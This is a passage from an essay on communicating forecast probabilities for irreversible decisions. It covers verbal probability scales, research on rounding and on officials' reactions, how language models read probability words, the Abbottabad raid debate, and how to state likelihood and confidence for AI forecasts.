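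The ban can't apply when every option is irreversible and no other evidence will arrive in time, because officials who refuse to use the forecast would just be acting on some other untested number. They can still check whether they would choose differently if the forecast were ten times too high or too low. If they would, they should say publicly that they are relying on judgment, so that nobody mistakes the 6% for a measurement.

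## Probability in words and in numbers

An accurate forecast can still mislead if the reader understands a different probability from the one the forecaster meant. This happens most easily when forecasters state probabilities in words rather than numbers.

Before President Kennedy approved the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, in which Cuban exiles tried to overthrow Fidel Castro, he asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to assess the plan. Among themselves, these military leaders put the chance of success at about 30%, but their written report said only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". According to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), the general who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favorable. In 1977 the general was still troubled that he had not insisted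 on figures.

US intelligence officials had run into the same problem ten years earlier. In March 1951 an official estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had agreed on the wording, writes in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The head of the State Department's planning staff had understood much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

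### Scales that tie words to numbers

Kent's solution was a chart that gave each phrase a number and a margin. The first version had eleven phrases, but Kent decided that the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions and that readers would miss them anyway, so the final version had five. It never became official. US agencies now use a similar scale with seven steps, which Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets out in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.)

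The last column of the table shows what people typically take each phrase to mean. The figures come from Mosteller and Youtz's synthesis of 20 studies, as quoted in Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*.

| Phrase | Kent's chart | US directive | Typical reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 2–12% | 1–5% | 3% (for "almost never") |
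| Very unlikely | | 5–20% | 8% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 20–45% | 16% |
| Roughly even chance | 40–60% | 45–55% | 50% |
| Likely | 63–87% | 55–80% | 69% |
| Very likely | | 80–95% | 85% |
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | 86% |

People who don't have the scale in front of them read "unlikely" as 16%, which is below the official range. Kent also warned that calling a 30% chance "improbable" would sound much more negative than the writer intended. Suppose a forecaster gives a patient a 30% chance of regaining consciousness, and a doctor who follows the US scale tells the family that recovery is "unlikely". A family that would continue treatment for any chance above 20% would interpret this as 16% and stop treatment.

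People typically read "likely" as a 69% chance and "unlikely" as 16%, which add up to 85% rather than 100%. A typical reader told that a dam is "likely to hold" will therefore infer a 31% chance of failure, while one told that it is "unlikely to fail" will infer 16%. Although the two phrases should mean the same thing, readers of the first infer almost twice the risk.

For rare events, the scale is too coarse even for people who have memorized it. "Almost no chance" covers risks from 1% to 5%, a fivefold difference. In the second section's example, the threshold for committing at once was a risk of 3.3%, so the phrase is compatible with either decision. The scale has no phrase for 0.1%. If an analyst calls a 0.1% risk "almost no chance" and the reader assumes the middle of the range, 3%, the reader overestimates the risk thirtyfold. The scale also stops at 99%, so if the threshold for a missile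 launch is 99%, it has no phrase for a warning certain enough to justify one.

Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) publishes a similar seven-range scale, the Probability Yardstick. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) says that analysts use the scale's terms instead of figures such as 55% to avoid making their judgments seem more precise than they are. Neither scale has changed recently. The US directive has had two technical amendments since 2015, one about the ombuds who handles analysts' complaints and one about annual training. The British guidance dates from March 2025 and lists no later update. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, argues that the US scale should be updated.

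A better choice of ranges would help. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) based scales on evidence about how readers interpret the phrases, and found that people understood these scales better than those then used by US and British intelligence and the UN's climate panel. But writers also have to use the scale. The 2017 US report on Russian interference in the presidential election included a scale of fourteen terms and used none of them in its key judgments.

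### What rounding costs

Friedman, Baker and colleagues measured how much information is lost when probabilities are expressed in words. They used 888,328 numerical forecasts that 1,832 people made in a geopolitical forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. They divided the scale from 0 to 100% into steps, as a set of phrases does, and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its step. With three equal steps, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. They then calculated how much worse the Brier score became on each of 380 questions.

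They tried four sets of steps. Two had seven steps each, one with the ranges of the US directive and the other with equal ranges, as in an older US guideline. The third had three steps, for the "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence that reports sometimes use in place of a probability. The fourth had two steps, for phrases such as "we judge that", which imply only that something is more likely than not. The table gives the average increase in the Brier score, so higher numbers are worse.

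| Forecasters | Seven steps, US directive | Seven equal steps | Three steps | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained teams | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236% | 562% |
| Everyone | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |

Rounding to the US scale costs most forecasters very little accuracy. The best forecasters lose much more because their numbers contain more information, and most of their loss comes from the two ends of the scale. With seven equal steps, rounding superforecasters' forecasts of 43–56% made their Brier score 1.8% worse, but rounding their forecasts below 15% made it 86% worse. For the whole group, rounding these low forecasts made the score 3.4% worse on average but slightly better on the median question. Ordinary forecasters' probabilities below 15% were therefore hardly more informative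 than saying 7% every time.

The largest percentages exaggerate the loss, because they are averages over questions and some of the original scores were close to zero. Rounding a forecast of 1% to 7% raises the penalty from 0.0001 to about 0.005 if the event doesn't happen, which is a fiftyfold increase but tiny in absolute terms. On the median question, rounding to seven equal steps worsened superforecasters' scores by 10%, compared with an average of 40%. The difference between 1% and 7% can still matter a great deal for a decision, since a user with a threshold of 3.3% would act on one forecast and not the other.

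These figures probably understate the loss from using real words. A reader who knew the scale perfectly would infer the midpoint, but the typical reader of "unlikely" infers half that. The study also can't show whether anyone can tell 0.1% from 1%. When the researchers repeated the analysis with the logarithmic score, they had to replace every forecast of 0 with 1% to avoid infinite penalties.

Rounding the average superforecaster's probabilities made a detectable difference unless the scale had at least about eleven equal steps. Training, practice and teamwork predicted how much useful detail a person's forecasts contained, while education and skill with numbers did not. If the best AI forecasters' numbers are similarly informative, a system that reports only "unlikely" or "very unlikely" discards useful information.

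### Do numbers make officials overconfident?

Many intelligence officials avoid expressing probabilities as numbers because they fear readers will trust the numbers too much. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this concern on 407 national security officials, mostly US military officers, and on about 3,000 members of the public.

In the first experiment, participants read about a proposed operation, such as a raid to rescue hostages in Syria. Some saw the chances in words and others in numbers. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, their support for the operation and their support for waiting for more information.

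Seeing probabilities as numbers made a group of 199 officials less willing to act and more willing to wait. Average support for the raid fell from 5.33 to 4.52, and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. An illusion of rigor should have had the opposite effect. Members of the public also became less supportive. In a second group of 208 officials, who read about three different operations, numbers lowered support by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. Numbers also didn't make people respond more strongly to good or bad odds. A stronger response would have suggested that they gave the analysts' judgments too much weight.

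Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser leave open why numbers made people more cautious. One possible reason is that people can multiply numbers. In one version of the raid, it was "likely" that the hostages were at the site and "very likely" that soldiers could get them out alive if they were there. The corresponding numbers were 65% and 80%, which multiply to a 52% chance of success, lower than the words suggest.

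Caution isn't always an advantage. The result also only partly carries over to AI forecasts. Participants in the hostage scenario read that the analysts' judgments were subjective and based on incomplete information, but an official who receives a bare "0.8%" from a computer may get no such warning.

The second experiment did find some harm from precision. Officials estimated probabilities themselves for 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or seven phrases. Those who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse, or 6–11% worse when the researchers converted the phrases to numbers in other ways. Their answers were also more extreme, averaging 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 for those who used phrases. Most of the harm came from the weakest estimators, and there was no significant difference among the better half.

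Numbers seem safe for people who read forecasts but risky for untrained people who produce them. An official who reads an AI forecast of 5% and decides that it "feels more like 1%" is now producing a forecast. Training may help. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly improved performance in a study of 1,894 national security officials.

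### How language models use probability words

A language model may use "unlikely" for a different probability from the one its reader infers. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of eleven phrases. The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people do and gave almost exactly 0, 50 and 100 for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

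Models and people disagreed most over "possible", which the models put at 51% on average and people at 37%. The human average is misleading, because some people take the word to mean a chance near zero and others near 50%. Kent had wanted to reserve "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. That would be useful for unprecedented events, but it's unlikely to work because readers evidently supply their own odds. A model given a report that calls a catastrophe "possible" may treat the chance as about 50%.

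The models also gave higher numbers than people did for both "likely" and "unlikely". Weak evidence suggests the gap is about two points larger for negative phrases. If a model writes that side effects are "unlikely", patients will on average be falsely reassured, because they will infer a lower risk than the model would assign to that word. If it writes that recovery is "unlikely", they will on average be too pessimistic.

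Petridis and colleagues then tested whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave it a number, asked for a matching phrase, and in a separate query asked what number that phrase meant. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was 4.5 points from the original number, Claude Opus 4.5's was 6.6 points off, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's was 15 points off. Some small models missed by about 27 points, which is worse than the 25-point error from answering 50 every time.

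Some of this error is unavoidable. If a model uses $k$ evenly spaced values for numbers spread over the whole scale, its average error can't be lower than $25/k$ points. For a seven-step scale that is 3.6 points, even if writer and reader agree perfectly. That error hardly matters for a forecast of 50%, but it would turn 1% into 4.6%. The test gives little evidence of how large the errors are near zero, because it used only 26 different numbers from the whole scale, and one would expect only one or two of them to be below 5%.

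A forecast can drift further from its original value as it passes from one reader to the next. Suppose an AI forecaster gives a dam a 1% chance of failing, and a second model summarizes this as "very unlikely". An official who takes the phrase in its usual sense will think the risk is 8%. If the official's office then gives the summary to a third model and tells it to use the US scale, that model may take the middle of the 5–20% range, which is 12.5%. Both figures are above the agency's threshold of 3.3%, although nobody has learned anything new about the dam.

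The probability a model assigns to a phrase may also depend on its own view of the subject. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work by Belem and colleagues, in which models gave the same phrase a higher probability when it was attached to a statement they rated as true. The effect was much larger than in people. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4's typical reading of "we doubt" differed by 40 percentage points between English and Chinese. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the result is a good reason for agencies that work in different languages to exchange probabilities as numbers.

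Even if a model and a reader agree on what a phrase means, the model may use it when it isn't warranted. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, fitted a value to each phrase according to whether GPT-4o's answers were correct when it used that phrase. On a set of science questions, the fitted value for "very likely" was 0.36, while people take it to mean 0.85. For "almost certain" it was 0.68, compared with 0.92 for people. These values shouldn't be taken as exact frequencies, because the value for "likely" was 0 and it is hard to believe that GPT-4o was wrong every time it used the word. The model is also old, and answering quiz questions isn't forecasting. Still, the gap for "very likely" is large enough to suggest that users shouldn't judge a model's reliability from its choice of words.

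The explanation that comes with a forecast can mislead as well. Petridis and colleagues summarize research by Steyvers and colleagues, who found that people overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer whether or not it was more accurate. The forecast about colds in the first section drew on 212 sources, and a long report on all of them would probably make its 7% more convincing without making it better calibrated. A reader can guard against this by looking at the number and the forecaster's record before reading the explanation to check particular steps.

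### Writing very small probabilities

Readers can also easily miss differences between very small numbers, such as the tenfold difference between 0.1% and 0.01%. Writing these as "1 in 1,000" and "1 in 10,000" makes the difference more visible, but the larger denominator then stands for the smaller risk. Someone comparing 1 in 1,000 with 1 in 200 has to do arithmetic to see that the second risk is five times the first. Using the same denominator for both, as in 1 in 1,000 and 5 in 1,000, makes this immediately clear.

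The format also seems to affect the estimates people give, as with the public's estimates of extinction risk in the last section. The effect on people who only read a forecast may be much smaller, but a forecaster who switches formats between reports could still make the risk appear to change.

The period matters as much as the format. If a dam has a 0.1% chance of failing each week, its chance of failing within a year is

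$$1-0.999^{52}\approx5.1\%.$$

On the US scale, the yearly risk is "very unlikely", while the weekly risk is too small for any of the scale's phrases. An official who compares a weekly forecast for one dam with a yearly forecast for another could easily send the engineers to the wrong dam.

Comparing a small risk with a familiar one can help, but the choice of comparison can alarm or reassure. In the seventh section's invented record, large dams failed at a rate of 0.0002% a week overall, and old earth dams in extreme rain failed at 0.3% a week. A 0.1% risk is 500 times the first rate and a third of the second. Both comparisons are correct, but a forecaster who gave only one could steer the decision. The most useful comparison is usually with the user's own threshold, because that determines what to do.

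### The requirement

A forecast for an irreversible decision should state the probability as a number, define any accompanying word by a published scale, and write small probabilities in a format that makes them easy to compare. For a dam, it might read "1 in 1,000 this week (0.1%)." The agency can then add "We act at 2 in 1,000" itself, so the forecasting model doesn't need the threshold. Any person or model that summarizes the forecast should keep the number. The dam forecast doesn't need a word, and since the US scale has none for 0.1%, it's better to omit one than to write "remote".

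Numbers also make it possible to check the forecaster. If the Joint Chiefs had given a hundred plans "a fair chance", nobody could have judged the Chiefs' calibration, because nobody would have known whether to expect 30 successes or 60.

The strongest argument for words is that they don't suggest precision the forecaster lacks. The US National Intelligence Council explained that exact figures "would imply more rigor than we intend", and the British guidance gives a similar reason. People may also anchor on a number, staying close to it even when they have good reason to move away. These are reasonable worries about a figure such as 0.13%, especially if the forecaster has no record that could support it. The experiments with officials found no sign that numbers made readers rash, but those officials had read a warning about the evidence, and the forecasts came from human analysts.

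A vague word hides how wide the uncertainty is and adds more, because readers disagree about what the word means. A forecaster who can't justify 0.13% can round it to 0.1% or give a range such as "between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 300". An agency with a threshold of 2 in 1,000 can see that this range includes its threshold, but it couldn't tell that from the word "remote".

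## Likelihood and confidence

An agency that receives a range such as "between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 300" knows that the forecaster is unsure, but may not know what to do about it. President Obama had this problem in spring 2011, when he had to decide whether to order a raid on a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and his advisers gave probabilities from 30% to 95% that Osama bin Laden was living there.

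### The Abbottabad debate

The CIA found the compound by following a man it took to be bin Laden's former courier, who had said on the phone that he was "with the same people as before". If the man was working for al-Qaeda again, bin Laden might well have been inside the compound, but its owner could also have been another terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse. The table draws mainly on *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013), which compiles the estimates from published accounts. The figure for Michael Leiter comes from a Washington Post report quoted in emptywheel's *WH Stenographer*.

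| Who | Probability that bin Laden was there |
|---|---|
| Leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden | 95% |
| Most of the others | about 80% |
| Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director | 60% |
| Michael Leiter, head of the National Counterterrorism Center | about 40% |
| A "Red Team" with instructions to question the evidence | 30% or 40% |

Accounts differ on the details. A profile of the CIA's lead analyst in Kompas (2011) puts that analyst's confidence at 80% at most.

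Morell told Obama that everyone had seen the same intelligence and that they disagreed because of their past experience. Counterterrorism officials trusted their methods after a recent run of successes. Morell had worked on the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war, and thought the evidence for those weapons had been "much stronger", according to Reason's *Osama Bin Laden Raid Launched Amidst Debate, Thin Evidence*. Even so, Bowden, in *The Hunt For ‘Geronimo’*, lists Morell among those who endorsed the raid, so he evidently considered a probability of 60% high enough.

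Obama complained that the discussion had produced "not more certainty but more confusion", and that his advisers were offering "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". He called the odds 50-50 and ordered the raid, which found bin Laden. That outcome favors the 95% estimate over the 40% one by a factor of only 2.4, so it does little to show who judged the evidence best.

### From a range to one number

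Friedman and Zeckhauser think Obama's advisers should have combined their estimates before the meeting. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone's probability can be found by offering them a choice of bets. Someone who would rather bet on a dictator's fall than on drawing a red marble from an urn with 30 red marbles in 100 must think the fall at least 30% likely.
2. Someone who is unsure whether the right probability is 40% or 80% has some view of how plausible each figure is.
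3. The only probability consistent with that view is the average, weighted by plausibility.
4. The expected result of acting now depends only on this average.
5. So for a choice made now, a range is equivalent to a single number.
6. Decision-makers can usually wait instead, and whether they should depends on how far new information might move the number.
7. So analysts should report one number and how far it might move.

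If estimates of 40% and 80% are equally plausible, the combined probability is 60%. If 80% is twice as plausible, it is 67%. The plain average of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is 69%, though Friedman and Zeckhauser would give the Red Team's estimate less weight because its instructions biased it downward. Obama's 50-50 was well below all of these averages. Friedman and Zeckhauser suspect that caution played a part. They think caution should affect the value placed on each outcome, not its probability, because a cautious person would lower the probability of finding bin Laden but raise the probability of a terrorist attack, and the number would then depend on what people hoped or feared.

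Step 4 is simple arithmetic. If a successful raid gains $G$, a failed one costs $L$, and the probability $p$ is itself uncertain with average $\bar p$, then

$$\mathbb E\bigl[pG-(1-p)L\bigr]=\bar pG-(1-\bar p)L .$$

For a given mean, the spread of $p$ doesn't affect the probability of a single event, but it can matter when several events share the same unknown probability. Suppose an agency has ten similar dams. If each has a known 5% chance of failing, the chance that three or more fail is 1.2%. If the right figure for all ten is equally likely to be 0% or 10%, each dam still has a 5% chance of failing, but the chance of three or more failures is 3.5%. The agency therefore needs to know the spread if it could cope with two failures but not three.

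### Two forecasts of 5%

Suppose an AI system forecasts a 5% chance that an old dam will fail in next spring's floods. Removing the dam is irreversible and costs 1 unit, but would avert a loss of 25 units if the dam would otherwise fail, so removal is worthwhile when the chance of failure is above 4%. If the forecast is firm, the agency should remove the dam now, because it would learn nothing by waiting a month.

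Now suppose that an inspection within the month will change the forecast to either 1% or 20%. For 5% to be the right forecast today, the chance of ending up at 1% must be 79%, and the chance of ending up at 20% must be 21%. An agency that waits will keep the dam in the first case, for an average loss of 0.25, and remove it in the second, for a cost of 1. On average it loses 0.41 instead of 1, so it should wait unless a month's delay costs more than 0.59. (This is the option value of waiting again.)

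Friedman and Zeckhauser give three versions of a 70% forecast for Abbottabad. In the last column, a successful raid is assumed to have a value of 1 and a failed one a value of −1, so the threshold is 50%.

| What the forecast might be in a month | Gain from waiting, before the cost of delay |
|---|---|
| 60%, 70% or 80%, equally likely | 0 |
| 80% (75% chance), 50% (20% chance) or 0% (5% chance) | 0.05 |
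| 100% (35% chance), 70% (50% chance) or 0% (15% chance) | 0.15 |

In the first version, the forecast will probably change, but not enough to alter the decision. The real situation in spring 2011 was probably closest to this version. Kompas reports that by about February the lead analyst had told the CIA's leaders the information was unlikely to improve and the opportunity would not last forever.

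In each version, the possible future forecasts must average 70%, because a forecaster who expects their own estimate to rise should raise it now. This provides a check on small probabilities, since a forecast of $p$ can have at most a $p/x$ chance of later reaching $x$ or more. A forecaster who says 1% but sees a 10% chance of saying 20% next month is being inconsistent, because that possibility alone requires a forecast of at least 2% today.

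Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* describes how CIA Director Michael Hayden briefed President Bush in 2007 about al-Kibar, a nuclear reactor in Syria. Analysts were virtually certain it was part of a weapons program, but they couldn't find the program's other parts, so Hayden could offer the conclusion only "with low confidence". Bush decided not to strike, although the evidence was better than it would be before the Abbottabad raid, and analysts agreed more. The reactor was years from producing material for a weapon, and analysts could still learn more about it. At Abbottabad there was little more they could learn, and the people in the compound might leave.

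### Is there always one number?

Some philosophers and statisticians deny that a person who is unsure must have a single probability. On their view, called imprecise probability, a set of probabilities such as "anything from 20% to 60%" can completely describe what someone believes. They can accept the bets in step 1 but dispute what the bets reveal. Someone may have no preference between a bet on the dictator and a bet on drawing red from an urn with 30 red marbles, and still have none when the urn holds 31. If the first two bets had been exactly equal in value, the extra marble would have made the person prefer the urn.

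They also reject step 2. A person who has no idea which figure is more plausible has not judged them all equally plausible. This matters most for rare events. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that "remote" could mean one in ten or one in a million. Spreading the weight evenly over the percentages in that range gives an average of 5%, while spreading it evenly on a logarithmic scale gives 0.9%. An agency with a threshold of 3.3% would act on the first average but not on the second, and the evidence does not favor either one.

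The economist Daniel Ellsberg found that most people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black marbles than on one with an unknown mix, whichever color wins. Friedman and Zeckhauser call this irrational because it implies that red and black each have less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn, even though the two chances must add up to 100%. That implication holds only if each choice reflects a single probability, and people may instead be judging each bet by its worst plausible odds.

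The objection is sound as a claim about belief, but the agency still has to decide what to do about the dam. If every probability in the set is on the same side of the threshold, the agency doesn't need a single number. If the set includes the threshold, the usual versions of the theory either permit both actions or add a rule, such as preparing for the worst case. That rule can be very expensive, since the worst plausible probability for almost any dam is high enough to justify removing it. A weighted average at least requires the forecaster to state the weights, which others can then dispute. For a rare event, the forecaster should report those weights with the average.

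### Did the numbers tell Obama anything?

John Kay's *The Point Of Probabilities*, which draws on ideas he developed with the economist Mervyn King, rejects the view that Obama had settled on a probability of 0.5 when he told the Abbottabad meeting, "this is a flip of the coin". On their reading, he meant that nobody knew whether bin Laden was there and that he had to decide without knowing. The percentages gave an appearance of knowledge that the advisers didn't have. Obama also uses "50-50" in his memoir, according to Ahmad (2020), in *Obama was ‘50-50’ certain about OBL’s presence in Abbottabad*, so the memoir doesn't settle the dispute.

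Kay and King are right that 80% here was not a measured frequency, and Friedman and Zeckhauser agree that Morell's 60% described only his beliefs. But the numbers very likely made a difference. Obama would surely not have sent soldiers into Pakistan if every adviser had said 2%, so the decision depended on bin Laden's presence being reasonably likely.

"50-50" can mean that analysts have weighed a lot of evidence and found it balanced, or that they have none. Both cases support the same choice today, but someone with no evidence has much more to gain by looking for some. The advisers' range mixed likelihood with confidence, and the director of national intelligence called the estimates percentages "of confidence". Obama's complaint therefore supports stating likelihood and confidence separately at least as well as it supports giving up numbers.

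### Averaging people who share evidence

Averaging forecasts counts each person as an independent source. Suppose eight advisers say 80%, one says 60% and one says 40%, which gives an average of 74%. If the eight all took their figure from the same CIA briefing, they should count as roughly one adviser, and the average would be 60%.

Averaging also fails when people have different evidence, but in the other direction. In an example from Friedman and Zeckhauser, two analysts both start by thinking a war is 5% likely. One learns that the country is secretly importing weapons and moves to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. The average is 35%, but each has a reason for alarm that the other lacks. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, Bayes' rule gives

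$$\frac{(0.30/0.70)\times(0.40/0.60)}{0.05/0.95}\approx5.4,$$

which is a probability of 84%.

Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that all analysts should first see the same evidence, and one person should then weight their estimates by credibility. This seems right, though it shifts the difficulty to whoever chooses the weights. It also means that the number of people who agree is a poor guide to how firm a forecast is.

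### How intelligence agencies state confidence

ODNI's Directive 203 treats confidence as a judgment about the basis for an estimate, including its logic, the quantity and quality of its sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. Under the directive, analysts must not state a confidence level, such as "high confidence," in the same sentence as a likelihood. They should also, where appropriate, identify indicators that would change the uncertainty.

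The directive does not define the confidence levels. A study released by ODNI (2024), using information up to April 2019, found that this omission had caused years of confusion. Several estimates from the early 2000s, including the 2002 report on Iraq's weapons, used confidence language without explaining it. Agencies later agreed on the labels "high", "moderate" and "low" but disagreed about the criteria, and most reports seemed to default to "moderate". The study considers whether to clarify the guidance, redesign the system, replace it or leave it unchanged.

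The study calls it nonsensical to say that a country will "almost certainly" invade and then express low confidence. But Hayden said much the same about al-Kibar, and Bush found it useful. Hayden meant that the evidence was thin. A single confidence label can't distinguish that meaning from how far the forecast might move. The study's objection would be reasonable under the second meaning, because a 98% forecast can have at most a 4% chance of falling to 50% or below.

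British guidance comes closer to what a decision-maker needs. PHIA says that analysts can also use a confidence rating to explain how susceptible a judgment is to change. It says the accompanying statement should give the source of the uncertainty and, where appropriate, ways to increase confidence.

### Whether officials use confidence as the theory says

Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and responsiveness to new information. They gave 223 national security professionals three scenarios, including a raid to free hostages, and varied the probability and each kind of confidence. The table shows average support for delaying the decision, on a seven-point scale.

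| | Analysts disagree | Analysts mostly agree |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate could change substantially | 5.32 | 5.19 |
| Estimate unlikely to change | 5.01 | 4.31 |

When analysts agreed, officials were much less keen to wait if waiting was unlikely to change the estimate. This is what the theory recommends, since by the argument about single numbers, delay gains nothing if the estimate won't change. But officials wanted to wait almost regardless when analysts disagreed. Disagreement can be a good reason to ask questions. When Obama asked why one adviser said 95% and another 60%, Morell's explanation about Iraq helped him judge both figures. So it's worth showing decision-makers the separate estimates alongside the combined one.

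Confidence labels seem to work less well than explanations of why an analyst is uncertain. *Probability and confidence* (Duke, 2023) reports experiments in which participants misinterpreted confidence levels, both in the ranges they gave and in their decisions about military operations. Adding numerical ranges improved their understanding of the probability phrases but not of the confidence levels. In a later experiment with 510 people, explaining the source of the analyst's uncertainty made approval of the operations match the confidence level more closely.

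### What the spread of AI forecasts measures

An AI forecaster can easily produce a range as well as a single number, but what the range means depends on how the system produced it.

Repeated runs of one system produce different forecasts because of chance in its searches and reasoning. The spread of these forecasts shows how far a single run is likely to be from the system's average. It does not reflect mistakes that every run makes, so if all the runs use the same false report about a dam, their forecasts may be close together but bad. Developers can also shrink the spread by turning down the model's randomness, which adds no evidence about the dam.

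Comparing different models catches some of these mistakes. But models are trained on much of the same text and search the same web, so they're likely to share errors. Under the formula for correlated cases in the fourth section, four models whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 count as only 1.2 independent models. Nobody knows the correlation for forecasts of rare events, so agreement among models is weak evidence that they are right. Disagreement is more informative. The estimates from AIRO's four models for the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 differed fivefold, so they can't all be the best estimate from the same evidence.

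A third approach trains a model to output a distribution over the probability itself. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, built the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, a small language model that reads a question and another model's forecast. In its simplest form it outputs a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The mean is the new forecast, and the variance is the uncertainty about it:

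$$\bar p=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(p)=\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{\alpha+\beta+1}.$$

The model can't learn how wide the curve should be from outcomes alone. Curves with parameters (3, 2) and (30, 20) both have a mean of 60%, but their standard deviations are 20 and 7 percentage points. Both get the same score whether or not the event happens, because the probability of a single outcome depends only on the mean. Step 4 can reduce a range to one number for the same reason.

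Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the calibrator to match human forecasts. For questions from Metaculus, it learned how much forecasters disagreed. For questions from Polymarket, it learned how much the price varied while the market was open, which is closer to how far a forecast might move. Neither directly measures how wrong the forecast might be, since people can agree on a mistake, as they did about AI progress.

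On 1,614 test questions, the method improved the Brier score of Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts from 0.146 to 0.125, though ordinary Platt scaling achieved most of that gain, reaching 0.129. On questions from Kalshi, a different platform, the new method improved the calibration of two other models, while Platt scaling made it worse.

Dai and colleagues also checked which measure of uncertainty best predicted errors. The confidence that models stated in words predicted them poorly, variation between runs did better, and the calibrator's variance was the most consistent. But part of the variance's success follows from the formulas. A perfectly calibrated forecast with mean $\bar p$ has an expected Brier score of $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, which is 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and 0.0475 for a forecast of 5%, and the formula for the variance contains the same factor. A fairer test would compare forecasts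 with the same mean and check whether the ones with wider curves did worse.

A learned distribution can help decide whether to wait if its width reflects how much evidence supports the forecast. Beta distributions with parameters (2, 38) and (20, 380) both give a dam a 5% chance of failing. If one comparable dam then fails, the first forecast rises to 7.3% and the second only to 5.2%. For other kinds of evidence, such as an inspection, a simpler method is to rerun the forecaster with each possible finding added and see how much the forecast changes.

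### The requirement

A forecast for an irreversible decision should give one probability and say what evidence could change it, by how much, and by when. For the old dam, it might read: "The dam has a 5% chance of failing in the spring floods. An inspection due by March 1 has about a four in five chance of lowering this to 1%, and about a one in five chance of raising it to 20%. We expect no other important evidence before the floods." If the forecaster combined estimates from several models or people, the separate estimates should follow.

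The statement about future movement is itself a forecast, and possibly an untested one. Forecasters may be as overconfident about what an inspection will show as they are about the dam, and they can't list evidence that nobody has thought of. An official who wants to avoid a hard decision can also nearly always find another inspection to wait for.

Predictions of how much a forecast will change are much easier to test than forecasts of disaster. An agency with 100 dams can compare 100 predicted changes with how much the forecasts changed a month later, even if every dam holds. If the forecasts regularly change more than the forecaster predicted, the agency should treat the next one as less firm. Setting an inspection date also limits delay. If March 1 passes without an inspection, the agency should act on its current forecast of 5%, unless the forecaster can show that a new date is realistic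 and that waiting is still justified.
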